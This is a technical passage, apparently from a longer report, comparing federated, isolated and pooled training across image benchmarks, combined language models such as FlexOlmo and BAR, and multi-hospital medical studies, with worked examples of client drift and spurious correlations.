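Client drift can spoil FedAvg's average. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is w², lowest at w = 0, and client B's is 9(w − 10)², lowest at w = 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 9, because B's loss rises more steeply.

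With a step size of 0.05, each local step moves A's copy a tenth of the way to 0 and B's copy nine tenths of the way to 10. The table shows where the common weight settles after many rounds.

| Local steps per round | Common weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 45 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 88 |
| Very many | 5.0 | 125 |

B's copy almost reaches its best weight in two steps and then barely moves, while A's copy keeps moving towards 0. With more steps per round, the average approaches the midpoint between the two clients' best weights. That midpoint is poor for both clients, with a loss of 25 for A and 225 for B, and is far from the best compromise.

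In this example, drift would do no lasting harm if both clients had the same best weight. Drift can do more harm in neural networks. A client with no pictures of trucks can lower its training loss by making the answer "truck" less likely for every image, so local training may erase what the common model has learned about trucks from other clients' data.

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that FedAvg's accuracy fell by up to about 55% when each client had examples of only one class. Giving all clients a common set of examples equal to 5% of the data raised accuracy by about 30% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. NIID-Bench, a 2022 benchmark by Li, Diao and colleagues, compared FedAvg with three methods meant to limit drift, and none of the four was best in every setting. These early studies mainly measured how much accuracy federated training loses under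 mismatch, not whether a client would do better alone.

### Isolated, federated and pooled training on the same splits

Abourayya and colleagues compared all three kinds of training and argued that any method for adapting models to individual clients should have to beat both isolated and pooled training. They also tested their own method, FedMosaic, in which clients exchange predictions on a public set of unlabelled images. Training on other models' predictions is called *distillation*. FedMosaic adds two safeguards. First, each client sends a confidence score with every prediction, and the server gives each image the label with the highest total score. The confidence score is based either on how common the predicted class is in the client's own data or on how decisive the prediction is. Second, each client multiplies its loss on the public images by a weight λ.

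If L_own is the client's current loss on its own data and L_pub its loss on the public images, the weight is

λ = exp(−(L_pub − L_own)/L_own).

λ is 1 when the two losses are equal, 0.37 when the public loss is twice the client's own, and 0.02 when it is five times as high. The confidence scores limit the influence of guesses, and λ lets a client ignore labels that conflict with its own data.

The table gives average test accuracies. In the "class shares" splits, the shares are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Office-10 contains photographs of objects from four sources, such as Amazon listings and webcams. For the splits by source or style alone, the figures are averages of the accuracies that Abourayya and colleagues report for each source. The last two rows split each source or style among five clients with two classes each.

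| Data and split | Isolated | FedAvg | Pooled | FedMosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes each | 99.32% | 76.72% | 99.28% | 99.40% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 88.01% | 64.42% | 87.90% | 88.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST, class shares | 98.23% | 83.71% | 99.28% | 98.43% |
| CIFAR-10, class shares | 83.91% | 70.28% | 87.90% | 86.15% |
| Office-10, by source | 66.9% | 53.8% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
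| DomainNet, by style | 65.0% | 47.9% | 61.5% | 70.1% |
| Office-10, by source and class | 86.79% | 37.25% | 40.92% | 89.06% |
| DomainNet, by style and class | 84.64% | 31.00% | 66.24% | 87.44% |

FedAvg is the worst of the four in every row. FedMosaic always beats isolated training, but by only 0.02 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. Abourayya and colleagues themselves ask whether collaboration is justified in such a setting, and whether a test that favours isolated models so strongly is sensible.

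The stated goal is to minimise each client's loss on its own distribution, and the isolated results must come from tests on that distribution, because a model that has seen only two of ten equally common classes cannot score more than 20% on a test with all ten. On a test with only its own two classes, that model would score 50% by guessing at random, while the pooled model would score 10%. This difference probably explains much of the 46-point advantage of isolated training over pooled training in the Office-10 row with two classes per client.

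On a shared target, a client that received the common model would overtake one that stayed isolated, however well the isolated client did on its own two classes. When all clients use the same model, its average accuracy over their separate tests equals its accuracy on an equal mixture of those tests. If that mixture contains the ten classes equally often, the pooled DomainNet model still scores about 66%, and even FedAvg scores 31%, while no isolated client with two classes can exceed 20%. The same holds in all four rows where clients have two classes each.

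This calculation does not work for FedMosaic, because each client ends up with a different model. FedMosaic's weighting rule may also be unsuitable for a shared target. A client that has never seen dogs will at first have a high loss on the public pictures of dogs. The rule then reduces the weight of the whole public dataset, although those pictures could fill the gap in the client's data.

In the splits by source or style alone, isolated clients train on all the classes but only one kind of image. The study doesn't report how isolated models perform on other clients' images, but its figures imply how accurate they would need to be to match the pooled model. The pooled Office-10 model averages 72.5% across the four sources, and the isolated Amazon model scores 71.4% on Amazon images. To match the pooled model on an equal mixture of the four sources, the Amazon model would have to average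 72.9% on the other three, higher than its score on the source it was trained on. The isolated Caltech model, which scores 38.7% on its own images, would need to average 84% on the others.

FedMosaic also depends on favourable public data. The researchers took the public images from the original training set, with equal numbers from every class, and removed the labels. They used 3,000 images for CIFAR-10. When they made the public set more uneven, accuracy fell but stayed at or above that of isolated training. In their Fashion-MNIST example, a client sends about 15 kilobytes of predictions per round instead of 2.6 megabytes of weights.

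### Clients with little data

The benefit of collaborating also depends on how much data each client has. Xiao and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 100 training images each from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They included isolated training and tested every client on data with the same distribution as its training data. The table shows accuracy at different levels of label skew, where the lowest α gives the most uneven split.

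| Data | α | Isolated | FedAvg | FedBN | LIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 77.7% | 60.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 51.0% | 67.8% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 41.2% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 78.1% | 14.0% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 35.0% | 24.5% | 43.1% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 14.4% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 29.0% |

Isolated training beats FedAvg when the split is very uneven and loses when it is more even. As α rises and the split becomes more even, each client has to distinguish more classes with the same 100 images, so the isolated model's accuracy falls sharply. FedAvg's accuracy rises a little because the clients drift apart less. The same pattern appears on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. At α = 0.01, isolated training reached 64.2% accuracy and FedAvg 7.9%, while at α = 0.5, isolated training reached 8.0% and FedAvg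 12.6%.

*FedBN* is the same as FedAvg except that each client keeps its own *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard range. On CIFAR-10, this change raises accuracy by 25 points at α = 0.1 but makes almost no difference at α = 1. Local layers can adapt a model to an unusual mix of classes, which helps if the test data have the same mix but could be a disadvantage if they contain all classes in equal numbers.

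At α = 1, the isolated models score 41.2% on tests that are somewhat easier than a balanced one, because some classes are more common than others. FedAvg's common model scores 68.3% on average, so it would almost certainly beat the isolated models on a balanced target too. As in the duopoly's MNIST test, however, collaboration gives clients both more kinds of image and more images. The clients have 10,000 images in total, and the study does not include an isolated client with that many, so it does not show how much of the 27-point advantage comes from seeing more kinds of image.

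Xiao and colleagues also noticed that when federated training has so little data, the middle layers of the network soon stop changing much. The *cosine similarity* between these layers' weights and their values after the second round stayed above 0.95, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in the same direction. When the researchers stopped averaging the middle layers after round 50, accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 43.1% on CIFAR-100. After the early rounds, the clients were learning from one another mainly through the first and last layers.

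The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since each client quickly memorizes its 100 images. Their method, LIPS, sets some of the middle layers' weights to zero every five rounds and then lets training change them again. It chooses the weights with the smallest product of current value and latest change. LIPS beats FedBN by 0.4 to 4.8 points in the table, with the largest gain on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1.

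### One model with information about each client

Another approach is to train one model for all clients and give it a description of each client's data. In Brännvall's method, each client summarises its training data in 32 numbers. The client appends a code for each image's label to the image's features, then applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The 32 numbers are the amounts of variation along the top 32 directions, and the network receives them together with each image.

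Brännvall divided the clients into groups with different classes and tested each client on its own classes. The experiments compared a new method with baselines that included isolated training, FedAvg and an ideal case in which each group pooled its data to train a separate model. On CIFAR-10 with five groups, the new method was 92.9% accurate and the pooled models were 92.7% accurate, compared with 85.6% for isolated training and 32.5% for FedAvg.

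These results also imply how accurate each method would be on a shared target that mixes all the groups' images equally. FedAvg's accuracy stays the same. An isolated model gets every image outside its own classes wrong, so its accuracy on the shared target is its accuracy on its own classes divided by the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Isolated, own classes | Isolated, equal mixture | FedAvg, either test |
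|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 38.4% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 26.1% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 17.1% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.0% | 17.2% |

Isolated training beats FedAvg in every comparison on clients' own classes but loses every one on the mixture. With ten groups, each client has only one class, so a perfect score there is trivial. Brännvall calls FedAvg's decline to 17.2% catastrophic, but on the mixture it is still better than the isolated models' 10%, though neither model would be much use. A good receiving firm would need a way to combine the data with less drift, since one network can learn all ten classes from pooled data.

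Brännvall's own model would not necessarily do well on the mixture, because its 32 extra numbers describe the client's training data and not the image being classified. With ten groups, all of a client's test images belong to the same class, so those numbers effectively identify the correct class, but they would be misleading on a shared target.

The extra numbers are more useful when clients label the same images differently. When two groups of clients assigned the ten labels to the MNIST digits in different orders, FedAvg scored 49.5%, against 98.1% for isolated training. FedAvg's score is about the best any common model could achieve from the image alone, because an answer that is right for one group is usually wrong for the other. The new method scored 99.2%. Its extra numbers indicate which kind of client the model is serving, so the model can label each group's images correctly.

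On CIFAR-10, the new method scored 80.8% in this setting, compared with 79.5% for separate group models and 66.8% for isolated training. Neither group's labels were useful to the other, but the two groups could still learn common visual features. A firm judged on its own target can therefore benefit from a partner whose labels conflict with its own.

Brännvall trained the new model on pooled data and left a test in federated rounds for later work. Pooling gave the model an advantage over the federated methods when each client had few images. As Brännvall cut the number of images per client from 4,000 to 200 without shrinking the pool as a whole, the new method's accuracy stayed at about 86%, while isolated training fell from 76.7% to 44.6%. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison lacks a pooled model without the 32 numbers, which would show how much they contribute under label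 skew. The pooled Fashion-MNIST result in the FedMosaic study looks suspiciously high beside Brännvall's. That model reportedly reached 99.28% on ten classes, while Brännvall's group models reached 93.7% with only five classes each.

Some methods use summaries like these to choose partners. FEROMA, the method of Li and colleagues, gives each client a profile of its data and averages models with weights proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between the clients' profiles. If two models are available, one from a client with an identical profile and one from a client at a distance of 2, they get weights of 88% and 12%. A threshold can exclude models with low weights. This makes sense for clients that have their own targets and want to avoid irrelevant partners. When clients share a target, the same rule could exclude the partner whose data would fill the gap. For example, an urban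 driving company would join other urban companies and reject the rural one.

### Language models trained apart and combined

Language models can be compared more directly because researchers usually test them on a common set of tasks. *FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a language model made of parts that different data owners can train without sharing their data with one another.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. In a *mixture of experts*, each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a *router* that chooses between them for each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built such a model as follows:

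1. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of general web text.
2. For each data owner, they copied the public model's feedforward networks and trained the copies on 50 billion tokens of that owner's data. During this training, the original networks worked alongside the copies, but they and the attention parts stayed frozen.
3. Each owner's expert also learned a *router vector* rᵢ, which started as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. For a token with representation x, the expert's score is rᵢ · x plus a correction.
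4. They placed all the experts side by side in one model and put their router vectors together. For each token, the model uses the four experts with the highest scores.

The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller test with three data owners, training the experts without it lowered the combined model's average score from 46.7 to 38.8. The researchers could also adjust the router afterwards, using only public documents that resemble each owner's data.

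The seven "closed" datasets, such as news articles and Reddit posts, were stand-ins, and the researchers had access to all of them. The table gives each expert's average score on all 31 tasks and its score in its own field, if the tasks covered that field. The last column gives the combined model's score in the same field.

| Expert's data | All tasks, expert alone | Own field, expert alone | Own field, combined model |
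|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 41.8 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Educational text | 41.6 | – | – |
| News | 32.5 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Creative writing | 31.7 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Code | 30.7 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Reddit | 30.7 | – | – |
| Academic papers | 29.5 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

The combined model averaged 52.4 across all tasks, at least 10.6 points more than any expert alone. But the maths, code and creative-writing experts each beat it in their own field. An owner of maths data would therefore prefer to train alone if its customers asked only about maths, and to collaborate if they asked about everything.

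The public model scored 42.4 before any owner trained it further, so every expert was worse on average than the model it started from. Training on one kind of text made the experts forget other things, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. An isolated owner with customers in every field would have done best to use the public model unchanged. The combined model scored 10.0 points higher than the public model, a gain of 24%. In the smaller test, its score rose from 36.9 to 47.8, or 30%. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41%, which does not match either pair of averages.

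The scores for the experts alone probably understate what an isolated owner could do. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shi and colleagues tested each expert without the public expert, although the two had trained together. An isolated owner also has the public model and could use both. The combined model also uses more computation per token, with about 20 billion active parameters instead of 7 billion.

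In the smaller test, a mixture of experts trained on all the data without restrictions scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo, but needed about twice as much computation. When trained with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the datasets apart therefore reduced performance only slightly.

Simpler ways of combining the experts did worse. Averaging the parameters of separately trained models (*model merging*) gave 39.6, and averaging their predictions with input-dependent weights gave 43.4. Such methods work best when the models stay close to their common starting point.

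Sharing an expert can reveal some of the data behind it. Shi and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 10,000 maths documents and tried to make them produce the rest. They succeeded for 1.6% of the documents with a separately trained maths model, 0.7% with FlexOlmo, and 0.1% with a model that had never seen the data.

FlexMoRE makes the experts smaller by storing a compressed version of the difference between each expert's weights and the public model's. With six of the FlexOlmo experts, this reduced the model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised the average score from 45.46 to 47.18. Pirchert and colleagues chose how much to compress each expert based on its score on the same tests, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

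### An overtaking test with maths and code

BAR, a successor to FlexOlmo, comes closer to testing the overtaking claim. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The later stages of training update the attention parts as well as the feedforward networks. BAR then averages the attention parts and retrains the router.

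They tested all the models on 19 benchmarks in seven categories, and the overall score gives each category equal weight. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they tested each single expert together with the original model. The table shows the overall score and three of the categories.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Maths expert | 39.3 | 29.0 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
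| Code expert | 38.8 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 50.4 |
| Tool-use expert | 37.2 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Safety expert | 35.6 | 28.7 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| Maths and code experts combined | 42.3 | 28.4 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| All four combined | 49.1 | 28.4 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Pooled retraining | 50.5 | 27.0 | 55.9 | 59.6 |

Suppose one firm owns the maths data and another the code data, and customers judge both on the overall score. The maths firm starts slightly ahead, at 39.3 against 38.8. If it gives its expert to the code firm and receives nothing in return, the code firm can use both experts and score 42.3, which puts it 3 points ahead of the maths firm. All the scores come from the same tests, and each firm's isolated model includes the original model it started from.

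The initial lead is only half a point, and the maths firm would have to provide some examples as well as its expert, because the router learned from a sample of data from both fields, equal to 5% of the instruction data. FlexOlmo does not need shared examples, because each router vector comes from one owner's data. Its combined model scored 51.3 on the full test before the optional router adjustment, only 1.1 points less than afterwards. A firm that published a FlexOlmo expert would in effect let competitors add it to their own private experts.

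The maths firm could also try to catch up by improving its own expert. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions, raised that expert's maths score by 13.9 points but its overall score by only 2.5. Since maths is one of seven categories, the firm would need about 21 more points in maths to close the remaining 3-point gap in overall score.

Model merging was again fragile. When Morrison and colleagues averaged models trained extensively in different fields, the result scored 6.5 and was almost unusable. When they left out the most extensive stage of that training, the averaged model scored 36.9, still lower than the maths expert alone.

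### The effect of broad pretraining

The results by category suggest that broad pretraining can close the gap between isolated and collaborating firms, but only for abilities the pretrained model has already acquired. In the BAR experiment, the four single experts scored between 28.5 and 29.0 on knowledge and the combined model scored 28.4, so collaborating brought no benefit. Collaborating did help on code. The original model had seen some code during pretraining but scored only 11.8, while the maths expert scored 22.1 and the combined model scored 49.9.

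Shi and colleagues also tried their method on a model with four times as much pretraining, which raised the starting score on the same eight groups of tasks from 36.9 to 43.1. Adding maths and code experts raised the score by another 9.7 points, to 52.8. In the earlier test, adding experts in maths, code and educational text had raised it by 10.9 points, so most of the gain from specialised data remained after the extra pretraining. However, the two tests used different numbers of examples and experts. Shi and colleagues also did not report how the new experts scored alone, so the gap between isolated and collaborating owners may have changed by a different amount.

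General data can help an isolated firm after pretraining as well. Morrison and colleagues trained their maths expert once on maths instructions alone and once with general instructions mixed in. With maths alone, its overall score was 25.8, lower than the original model's 31.3. With the mix, it was 36.8. The same change added 5.7 points for code, 9.0 for tool use and 3.7 for safety. A firm can get general data without a competitor's help, so a comparison that leaves it out overstates a partner's value.

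## Hospital studies: models tested on patients from other sites

Researchers choose how participants' data differ in controlled experiments, but hospitals' data already differ because hospitals treat different populations, use different scanners and may record the same outcome in different ways. Covariate shift, label skew and concept shift can all occur at once. Hospitals also have a practical reason to collaborate. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026) points out that doctors now divide many common cancers into rarer types, so researchers have few patients of each type, spread over many places.

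Researchers can test a hospital's model on patients from the same hospital who were left out of its training data, or on patients from other hospitals. The first test corresponds to an own target, and an average over all the hospitals' patients approximates a shared target. The correspondence is loose because hospitals seldom compete on one common test, and each mainly needs a model for its own patients.

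### Predicting the oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients

In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021) compared isolated and federated training at 20 sites on four continents. Their model, EXAM, predicts how much oxygen support a patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving in the emergency department. Its inputs are a chest X-ray and about 20 items from the medical record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

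The sites contributed 16,148 cases. According to the supplementary tables of *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, the largest site had 2,994 cases and the smallest had 24. The share of patients who had tested positive for the virus ranged from 5% at one site to 100% at six.

Each site kept 20% of its cases for testing. The researchers trained an isolated model at each site and a common model with FedAvg. They measured performance by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who needed a given level of support than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The table shows the AUC averaged over three levels of support and the sites.

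| Prediction | Isolated models, own patients | Isolated models, other sites' patients | Common model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.920 |
| After 72 hours | 0.760 | 0.669 | 0.899 |

For the 24-hour prediction, the common model's advantage over the isolated models is 0.125 on a site's own patients and 0.253 on other sites' patients. The advantage doubles because the isolated models do worse at other sites. They rank about 20% of patient pairs in the wrong order at their own site and 33% at other sites, compared with 8% for the common model.

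In the text, Dayan and colleagues define the external score as an average over all sites, but in a figure caption they define it as an average over all sites except the home site. The difference is small, since including the home site would raise an average of 0.667 to only about 0.674.

Every site received the common model, so no site overtook another. Dayan and colleagues report that the common model did better at individual sites than any model trained only on local data. If the largest site had contributed its updates but kept using a model trained only on its own data, even the site with 24 cases would have had a better model than the largest site. If the largest site had instead withheld its updates, the common model might have been worse, but the study did not measure by how much.

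The comparison at Site 12, which had 346 cases, comes close to this situation. The site could have used its own model or one from five larger sites in the Boston area. The common model predicted its patients' needs after 72 hours better than its own model and the Boston models did.

### Large and small sites

An average over sites can hide large differences in what each site gains. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that federated training improved predictions on every site's own test set, including at sites with relatively large datasets. Its supplementary tables compare the common model with models that six sites each trained alone. This table gives the midpoints of the reported ranges for the improvement in AUC for identifying patients who needed any oxygen support.

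| Site | Cases | Improvement in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,994 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 1,786 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 1,065 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 853 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 637 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 346 | 0.048 |

The largest site gained least. The figures are rough, because the reported ranges are too narrow to be consistent with the significance tests reported alongside them. It is also unclear whose patients the researchers used to measure the gains. If they used each site's own patients, the largest site had little to gain from collaborating when tested on its own patients, though its gain on a shared target could still have been large.

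A large dataset did not guarantee good predictions elsewhere. For the 24-hour prediction, the size of a site's dataset had a correlation of 0.43 with its isolated model's score on other sites' patients, so size explains less than a fifth of the variation in scores. Nearly all of the 99 patients at site 16 had mild illness, and the common model identified more of the severe cases there, with fewer false alarms, than the local model did. None of the patients at site 14 needed extra oxygen, so the researchers could not calculate an AUC for that site.

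The common model also learned from about 20 times as many cases as the average isolated model. No isolated model had an equally large dataset, so the study cannot separate the benefit of more cases from the benefit of more varied ones. But the isolated models also relied on some outside data. The researchers had pretrained the part that processes X-rays on CheXpert, a public collection, and standardised the medical records with statistics from one group of hospitals.

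They then tested the common model at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. At the largest, with 840 patients, its average AUC was 0.944 for the 24-hour prediction. At the second, it identified every patient who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, but there were only four such patients. These tests show that the common model worked at new sites, but they did not compare it with isolated models.

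The outcome may also have meant different things at different times and places. The model learned from the oxygen that patients received, which was not always what they needed. Early in the pandemic, doctors gave many patients high-flow oxygen as a precaution. If some hospitals did this more than others, the sites' data contained concept shift.

### Outlining brain tumours at 71 sites

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The study covers 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Of these sites, 49 took part in federated training, 16 contributed only through an existing public collection, and six served only for testing.

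The researchers started with a public model trained on the public collection of 231 cases. They measured its performance, and later that of the federated model, by the *Dice score*. This is twice the overlap between the regions outlined by the model and by an expert, divided by the total size of the two regions. If the model and the expert each mark 100 points and agree on 80, the score is 0.8.

The table shows the public model's scores and the federated model's relative improvement. The "enhancing tumour" is the part that appears bright after an injection of contrast agent. The "tumour core" includes the enhancing tumour and dead tissue, and is the part that surgeons usually remove. The "whole tumour" also includes the surrounding swelling.

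| Region | Public model, participants' patients | Improvement, participants' patients | Improvement, patients at the six unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The federated model also outperformed the public model at unseen sites, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of the participants' scanners. For the enhancing tumour and the tumour core, the improvement was larger at the participating sites. The public model's scores may have differed between the two groups of patients, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The abstract gives a 23% improvement for the whole tumour, but the results section gives 16%.

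These percentages measure improvement over the public model, not over a model that a hospital trained alone. A hospital that trained the public model further on its own scans would probably have improved it too. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, a 2026 review, describes the project as an update of a publicly available algorithm and puts the gain at about 25%.

Pati and colleagues also ran a test closer to isolated training. The four largest participants, each with more than 200 cases, separately trained the public model on their own data. The researchers then combined the four models and compared them with the federated model on 154 patients from unseen sites. The differences were not statistically significant for any region. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but this comparison does not establish that. Combining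 the four models is itself a form of collaboration, so the combined score does not measure how well one large hospital would do alone.

The result suggests that a few well-chosen partners may be enough. An intermediate federated model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, also performed about as well on unseen patients as the final model, which was trained on more than twice as many cases. Pati and colleagues offer two explanations. The public model that each large hospital started from had already been trained on varied data from 16 sites. The intermediate model was already within the range of disagreement between human experts, so there was little room to improve.

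### The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge is a competition that grew out of this work. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports on the 2022 edition, which had two tasks. In the first, seven teams proposed ways to combine model updates in a simulated federation of 23 sites. In the second, the organisers sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions, which tested them on their own patients' data.

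Most teams in the first task used *adaptive aggregation*, which adjusts each site's influence during training instead of fixing it by the number of cases. One popular method multiplies a site's share of the data by a term that shrinks as the site's model weights move away from the average. If one site has three times as many cases as another but its weights are twice as far from the average, FedAvg gives it three times as much influence, while the adaptive method gives it one and a half times as much.

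This can limit client drift and protect the common model from a site with faulty labels, but it could reduce the influence of a site whose unusual patients are missing from the other sites' data.

Some teams found in their own experiments that adaptive methods outperformed FedAvg, but no single method was clearly best. The official ranking combines accuracy and training speed. The winner had an average ranking score of 2.75 and the last team 5.85, where lower is better. These scores cannot be converted into a gain in Dice score. The teams differed in which sites they chose to train in each round, as well as in how they aggregated. The winning team used only the six largest sites.

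In the second task, the best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions but did noticeably worse at several, including institutions 10, 11, 16 and 30. The main difficulties were with the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The best model sometimes missed a small second tumour or mistook another disease for swelling. It failed on individual patients even at institutions whose data it had been trained on, so including a site in training does not guarantee good results there.

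Some apparent failures may have been errors in the experts' outlines. The organisers inspected 1,201 test cases and found major errors in 125 of them. Excluding these did not change the results significantly. All 41 models were trained on a central collection, so this task compares methods on patients from many hospitals but does not test models trained in isolation.

The problem remained difficult in later editions of the challenge. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026) lists the best average Dice scores in the 2024 edition as 0.73 for the enhancing tumour, 0.76 for the tumour core and 0.75 for the whole tumour.

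### When another hospital's data do harm

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's data can make a model worse even when the test includes patients from the second hospital. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and treated each collection as one hospital. For nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a model trained on the first hospital's data with one trained on both.

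Each test had four groups of patients, those with and without the disease at each hospital. The researchers recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. This *worst-group accuracy* fell in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%) when they added the second hospital's data to the training data.

They attribute most of the damage to a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that has no medical basis. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at the other, any mark that identifies the hospital helps to predict the disease. X-rays contain many such marks. A network could identify which of the four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from its centre.

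Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 X-rays. At A, 400 patients have fluid around the lungs, and at B, 60 do. These rates are close to the 40.3% and 6.0% in two of the collections. At both hospitals, a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with the fluid and 20% of those without it.

At A, 320 patients with the disease and 120 without it have the shadow. Most patients with the shadow are ill, so a model trained only on A learns to diagnose the disease whenever the shadow appears. At B, 48 patients with the shadow have the disease and 188 do not. A model that trains on both hospitals and can tell their images apart makes fewer mistakes if it ignores the shadow at B and classifies everyone there as healthy.

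| Group | X-rays | Accuracy after training on A | Accuracy after training on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with disease | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| A, without disease | 600 | 80% | 80% |
| B, with disease | 60 | 80% | 0% |
| B, without disease | 940 | 80% | 100% |
| All patients | 2,000 | 80% | 87% |

The extra data raise average accuracy from 80% to 87% but lower worst-group accuracy from 80% to zero. If the model could not tell the hospitals apart, it would keep using the shadow, because 54% of all patients with a shadow have the disease. The disease looks the same at both hospitals, so the problem is not a conflict that raises the joint error.

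Suppose a third hospital has the same scanners as B but the disease rate of A. The model trained on both hospitals would miss every ill patient there and be 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only on A. The spurious correlation improves average accuracy only while each hospital's disease rate stays the same.

The X-ray results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose in the groups where the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis and fell in the groups where it was misleading. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the lower its disease rate was relative to the first hospital's. The effect also depended on the task. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

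Whether these are failures depends partly on the measure. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work by Zech and colleagues (2018), who found that training on two hospitals' X-rays raised average accuracy on a test set from both. In the example, too, the average improves while one group is neglected. A possible remedy there is to flag everyone at B whose chance of disease is above 10%. The combined model would give patients at B a 20% chance if they have the shadow and less than 2% if they do not, so this threshold would restore 80% accuracy in all four groups.

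Compton and colleagues also tried *balancing*, which removes healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. In the example, B would keep its 60 ill patients and only 90 of its 940 healthy ones, so knowing the hospital would no longer help predict the diagnosis. In the experiments, balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, and 33 of them became better than training on one hospital. But balancing also discards data, and it reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 combinations that had been helpful from the start.

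The study also controls for dataset size, which the COVID-19 study does not. When the researchers limited the combined dataset to the size of the first hospital's, adding the second hospital's data did harm in 51% of cases, compared with 43% without the limit. Part of the usual benefit therefore came from having more images. In the other 49%, the second hospital's data helped without making the dataset larger, probably because they made the training data more varied and closer to the test data.

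### Choosing which hospital's data to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, build on this work and ask how a hospital should choose its partners. They describe the study by Compton and colleagues as the closest to their own, but focus on practical rules instead of spurious correlations. They use eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals, to predict which patients will die.

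In the main example, a hospital has used all its own records and can add records from any of 11 other hospitals. The test patients all come from the first hospital, so its target is its own population. Adding another hospital's records may raise or lower the model's AUC on these patients.

The most direct way to choose is to train a model with each possible addition and test it at home. With 11 candidates, however, there are 2,047 possible combinations. Shen and colleagues therefore look for a shortcut:

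1. Measure how different each candidate's records are from the hospital's own, using a small sample.
2. Check which measure of difference best predicts how badly a model trained at one hospital performs at another.
3. Use that measure to rank the candidates, and add the most similar hospitals first.

They explain the danger of adding data with a simple formula. If a hospital has n₁ records at distance d₁ from the test data and adds n₂ records at distance d₂, the distance of the combined data is

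(n₁d₁ + n₂d₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

For example, if a hospital has 1,000 records at a distance of 0.1 and adds 4,000 at a distance of 0.5, the combined distance is 0.42. The hospital then has five times as many records, but they represent its patients much less well. The model improves only if the benefit of more records outweighs the harm from the poorer match.

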